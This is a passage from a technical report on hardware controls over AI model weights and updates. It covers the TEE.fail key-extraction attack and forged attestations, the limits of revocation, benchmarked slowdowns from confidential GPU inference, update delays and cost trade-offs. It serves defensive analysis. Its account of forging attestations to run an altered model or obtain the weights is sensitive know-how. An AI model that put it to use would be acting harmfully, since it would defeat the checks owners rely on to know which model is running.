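Attestation works only if nobody has copied the chip's signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail that could extract such keys. The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device uses ordinary electronic parts that cost less than $1,000.

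The researchers extracted keys from machines protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs relies on a protected virtual machine on the central processor, so the stolen keys also let the researchers run AI programs outside any TEE while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they also forged an Intel attestation containing meaningless measurements, which passed at Intel's highest trust level.

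A stolen attestation key undermines the evidence for all four claims. Gloria Z explains that whoever has the key can sign a report containing any measurements, even without the chip. An attacker could report the approved loader and weights while running something else. They could also use the false report to get a key service to release the real weights, so the attack threatens secrecy as well as integrity.

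Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and neither plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel can't correct the weakness with a microcode update because it lies in the hardware that encrypts memory. The companies' position is reasonable for an owner who runs servers in a guarded building, but much less helpful to a customer who wants protection from the cloud operator, whose staff can open the servers.

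A verifier that accepts attestations from any genuine Intel or AMD chip will also accept those signed with a key that an attacker extracted from their own chip. Model owners can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from listed chips in buildings they trust. An attacker would then have to extract a key from one of those chips.

### What revocation can repair

Revoking a key or certificate means declaring it no longer valid. Verifiers check the manufacturer's list of revoked certificates and refuse any attestation that depends on one of them. If the manufacturer learns which key an attacker has stolen, it can revoke that key, and the attacker can no longer use it with any verifier that has the new list. An attacker might try to keep the new list from reaching a verifier, so each copy should expire after a short time.

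A similar method works for flaws that new firmware can fix. Because AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware version, a verifier can reject a machine running old firmware and accept it again after an update. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a flaw is found and fixed.

Revocation is much less useful against TEE.fail. Nobody can tell from an attestation whether its key has been copied, so the manufacturer may never learn which key to revoke. A new key on the same chip would also be vulnerable, because the hardware weakness would remain. Revoking the keys of every affected processor would solve that problem but would also shut out all honest owners.

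Revocation also cannot undo what has already happened. Suppose an attacker steals a key in March and the manufacturer revokes it in June. If the attacker used the key to obtain a model's weights in April, the attacker still has those weights. Attestations signed with the key between March and June no longer prove which model was running, even if most of them were genuine. The owner would have to reload the affected servers from signed files and rerun a sample of the logged requests to look for answers that the approved model would not have given.

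## What the controls cost

Hardware controls slow computers down and take up staff time, and the total burden depends mainly on how often the controls run. Confidential inference, in which a model answers users inside a TEE, slows every request. A control that only checks updates takes time when a server loads or changes a model and almost none in between. Even in a month without updates, both need someone to run the key service and keep the list of approved measurements current.

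### A daily budget for one server

Suppose a server with eight accelerators is busy all day. Confidential inference cuts its throughput (the amount of text it produces per second) by 3% if engineers have tuned the software, and by 35% if they haven't. Each controlled update stops the server for ten minutes, and maintaining the controls takes 40 hours of staff time a month. The two percentages are close to measured results on recent hardware, and the other figures are assumptions.

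| Item | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Confidential inference, tuned | 43 minutes of computing |
| Confidential inference, untuned | 8.4 hours of computing |
| One controlled update a month | 20 seconds of computing |
| One controlled update a week | 1.4 minutes of computing |
| One controlled update every five hours | 48 minutes of computing |
| Standing work | 80 minutes of staff time |

Updates would cost as much as tuned confidential inference only if the owner updated the model more than four times a day. The standing work burdens small operators most, because an operator with 100 identical servers does it once for all of them, which comes to 48 seconds of staff time per server.

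Owners can't yet rely on any accelerator to lock its own weights. An owner who distrusts the cloud operator therefore needs confidential mode to protect the weights between updates, which slows every request.

### Large models on confidential GPUs

The best recent results come from Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing. They ran each test twice on the same machine, once with protection on and once with it off. Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a rented Google Cloud machine for Mozilla in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, reports tests of models on an H100 and on Intel processors with no GPU.

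| Hardware | Model | Throughput lost to protection |
|---|---|---|
| Eight NVIDIA B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | About 3% |
| Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| One B200, Intel TDX, unmodified SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| One H100, AMD processor | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| One Intel processor, TDX | Llama2 | 6–11% |
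| One Intel processor, SGX | Llama2 | 5–6% |

The results vary so much because confidential mode hardly affects a GPU's arithmetic but slows its communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the main processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added

185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

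to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third.

SGLang had a different problem. It normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and recorded long sequences of commands so the processor could start each one with a single command. After these changes, a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 typically lost about 1%, and 6.5% at worst. Most of their tuned and untuned tests used different models, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't isolate the effect of the changes. But they also report that the new copying method cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed outside confidential mode.

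Software can't eliminate the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. That traffic is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so the slowdown is greatest when answers are short. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, protection reduced throughput by 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only 1% for answers of 2,048. A customer-service model that gives brief replies could therefore lose much more throughput than the headline 3%.

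Wang, Waqas and Smith found that users of a protected H100 also waited longer for an answer to begin, by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model's limit fell from 1.01 requests per second to 0.84. They report the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, protected figure. They advise owners to start with 15–25% spare capacity. They didn't investigate the causes, so better software might recover some of the loss.

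Small models may not need a GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected Intel processor when there were few simultaneous requests, but the processor's advantage disappeared at 128. The advantage also shrinks when a model is too large for one processor's memory. Across two processors, TDX added 12–24% overhead and SGX added up to 230%.

### Phones and other small devices

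Results for small devices vary even more, and most come from prototypes that researchers built to prevent theft.

Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, ran eight models under Arm's CCA, the largest with 1.1 billion weights. No CCA hardware existed at the time, so they used Arm's simulator and counted processor instructions instead of measuring time. Protection added at most 22% to the instruction count compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator doesn't accurately model caches or memory delays, and the researchers call the figures preliminary.

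Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested their system, *TZ-LLM*, on real hardware, though on an Orange Pi development board rather than a phone. It runs models of up to 8 billion weights inside Arm's TrustZone. A phone can't reserve 8 gigabytes of protected memory all day, so the system has to claim the memory and load the model when a user makes a request. Doing this one step at a time adds 11.6 seconds. Decryption takes only 0.9 seconds of that, while finding enough adjoining memory can take 4.2. *TZ-LLM* hides most of the delay by loading later layers while the chip computes earlier ones. Compared with an unprotected system that loads in the same way, it took 5–28% longer on average to produce the first token, depending on the model and task, and produced later tokens 1–5% more slowly.

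Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, split the work between a TEE and an ordinary GPU. The TEE scrambles the weights once with secret random matrices, then scrambles each input and unscrambles the answer. In simplified form, for an input *X*, weights *W* and secret matrices *P*, *Q* and *S*, the GPU computes

(*PXQ*)(*Q*⁻¹*WS*) = *PXWS*

The TEE holds *P* and *S*, so it can recover *XW*. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic without holding the unscrambled weights. On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer as an unprotected GPU, but it was eight to nine times faster than running everything inside the TEE. The largest model tested was GPT-2-xl, which is small by current standards. Amulet protects only against theft, because the scrambled weights sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker can overwrite them.

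In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues report almost no slowdown from running small vision and text models in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the board's AI chip. One model ran 1.4% faster than the unprotected version because they had also reduced how often the chip interrupted the processor.

### Updating a one-terabyte model

Without any checks, new weights can reach a running model in seconds. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, report updating Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, in 7.53 seconds. The test used 48 machines with eight H100s each. Thirty-two of the machines trained the model, and the other 16 ran four copies of it, each about 2 terabytes. On a smaller cluster, they cut the time for a 235-billion-weight model from 64.72 to 3.49 seconds, mainly by sending each GPU only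 the weights it needed and preparing one layer while sending another. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a similar improvement in SGLang, from 53 to 7.2 seconds for Kimi K2.

To estimate how much time the checks would add, suppose an owner loads a one-terabyte model onto a server with eight B200 GPUs. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model fits. The table uses Asad and Grunseid's speeds for decryption and for encrypted copying to a GPU. The hashing speed and the last two rows are assumptions.

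| Step | Speed of one stream | One stream | Eight streams at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights | 2 GB per second | 500 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Decrypt them | 13.9 GB per second | 72 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Copy them to the GPUs | 10 GB per second | 100 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Attest and obtain the key | – | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Restart and run a short test | – | 180 seconds | 180 seconds |
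| Total | – | 14.7 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

The last column assumes that eight streams don't slow one another down. Copying could also take longer than the table shows, since Asad and Grunseid give a speed of only 3.5 gigabytes per second elsewhere in their paper. At that speed, one stream would need nearly five minutes, compared with 19 seconds on an unprotected machine.

Users don't have to wait for all of these steps. A server with a spare terabyte of protected main memory can hash and decrypt the new weights while the old model keeps serving requests. Collecting three signatures might take hours, but that also happens before the switch. An owner with several servers can update them one at a time and send users to the others.

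For a monthly release, even the longer total is about 0.03% of the month. Most owners would hardly notice it compared with the days they spend testing a new version.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

Reinforcement learning can update the inference server after every training step. If each update in a 1,000-step run had to go through the full procedure, the delays would add up as follows.

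| Delay at each step | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 7.53 seconds, as in the unchecked Kimi K2 test | 2.1 hours |
| 4.9 minutes, with eight streams | 3.4 days |
| 14.7 minutes, with one stream | 10.2 days |
| Two hours, waiting for signatures alone | 83 days |

The comparison isn't exact, because the Kimi K2 test used far more machines. Automatic signing and updating without a restart would also remove most of the delay. But confidential mode slows updates even without a signature check. The fast methods send weights over the network directly from one GPU's memory to another's. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs instead. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. At 3 gigabytes per second, a terabyte takes about five and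 a half minutes.

Confidential mode has also slowed frequent loading of much smaller models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 repeatedly between three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off. With a 40-second deadline, the GPU finished about half of its requests in time with confidential mode on and 70% with it off. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the extra encryption and decryption during loading.

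Sending only the changed weights would reduce the traffic. According to Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026), about 99% of a model's weights are bit-for-bit identical from one reinforcement learning step to the next.

Checking the result doesn't become cheaper to the same degree. A hash tree lets a controller rehash only the blocks that have changed, but a 4-kilobyte block holds 2,048 weights at two bytes each. If 1% of the weights change at random positions, the chance that a block stays the same is

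0.99²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 0.000000001

Nearly every block of the model changes at each step, so the controller has to hash the whole model again. It could instead check a signature on each file of changes, apply the changes itself, and hash the full model only every hundred steps or so. An error or an attack might then go unnoticed until the next full check.

It makes more sense to approve the training job once, including its code, data and starting weights, and let it update its own closed cluster freely than to approve each update. The full procedure then applies only when a finished model leaves the cluster to serve the public. This is harder for Cursor's Composer, because Cursor can release a retrained version to users every five hours. For a one-terabyte model, the controls would take up 24 to 71 minutes of each server's day. Many companies could accept that, but they would also need signers on duty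 day and night.

### Keeping attestation working

Every control adds software that must be correct, such as the loader, the key service and the program that checks attestations. Engineers can keep some of it small. *TZ-LLM* needs only about 1,000 lines of trusted driver code for the AI chip, because the ordinary driver of roughly 60,000 lines handles everything that doesn't need protection. Moon and colleagues cut their whole protected system image to 17.4 megabytes. But both systems are for one family of small chips, and a data-centre server with several GPUs needs far more software.

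Someone also has to establish which measurement is the right one. Outsiders can work it out only if the program has a reproducible build. Otherwise, they have to trust whoever built it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a reproducible build requires the compiler, the container builder and the tool that packages the protected program to give identical results each time. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of TEE software, found that reproducible builds were the exception. According to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), the build process for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves generally isn't reproducible either. The paper's own builds are reproducible because they fix the exact version of every component, so each security fix to a component requires a new build and a new measurement.

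Firmware patches also change the measurements. If each server has five separately patched parts and the operator installs patches gradually, the servers can have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of old and new versions during the rollout. The policy can list each part separately, so it needs only ten approved values, but engineers may have to test many of the combinations. The owner must also keep the old values approved until every server has its patches, yet remove them soon enough to shut out machines with known flaws.

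A key service can turn a small failure into a long outage. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, which rarely matters because servers need it only when they load weights. But if a power cut stops both the servers and the key service, and the key service can't start without one of those servers, neither can restart. A second key service in another building reduces this risk, but it also gives attackers another place to look for the key.

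Owners also depend on chip makers for certificates, firmware and continued support. Intel has withdrawn SGX from processors for personal devices, so a company that had built its laptop product on SGX would need a new design. Confidential mode also makes slow servers harder to diagnose. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables NVIDIA's usual tools for timing and profiling GPU programs, because the tools could leak protected data.

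Emergency repairs are slower too. Suppose a model starts revealing other customers' orders, and an engineer finds that adding one line to the system prompt stops it. Without controls, the engineer could install the line in five minutes. If finding three signers takes two hours, and the model reveals ten orders an hour, the delay exposes about 20 more orders. The owner can avoid most of this harm by letting any one signer stop the service while still requiring three to change the model. An attacker with one signer's key could then cause an outage but couldn't install anything.

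### When the controls are worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how likely tampering has to be before protection pays for itself. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the controls, *L* the loss from a successful attack, and *r* the fraction of attacks that the controls would prevent. The controls break even when the yearly chance of an attack is

*p* = *C* / (*rL*)

A company with ten servers that each cost $200,000 a year would lose 3% of its total server spending, or $60,000 a year, to tuned confidential inference. Staff time of 40 hours a month, at $100 an hour, would add $48,000 a year. If an altered model would cost the company $2 million and the controls would stop half of all attacks, the controls would break even when the chance of an attack is about 11% a year. With untuned software, that threshold rises to 75%. If the company could buy a lock on updates that didn't slow inference,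 the threshold would fall to about 5%.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that an ordinary company would often be right to refuse hardware controls. Criminals usually have little to gain from altering a customer-service model. Signed files, a separate administrator key and a closed network stop many of the likely attacks for much less money. Hardware controls could also cause more outages than they prevent, especially at a company where nobody understands attestation.

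The result changes when one model serves many people or makes dangerous decisions. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers and spends ten times as much on staff, so the controls cost about $6.5 million a year. If an altered model could do $5 billion of damage, the controls break even when the chance of an attack is 0.26% a year, or about one attack in 400 years. A government might well consider the risk to a model used in a hospital network or a power grid higher than that. Nobody has good data on how often such attacks happen, so the operator has to estimate the risk.

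Some owners already use confidential inference to keep users' data or their own weights secret, so they already have the slowdown it causes. To control updates, they mainly need to add a signature check to the loader, a version counter and a rule that no single administrator can change the key-release policy. This is worthwhile even for a fairly ordinary service, if the company has the staff to maintain it.
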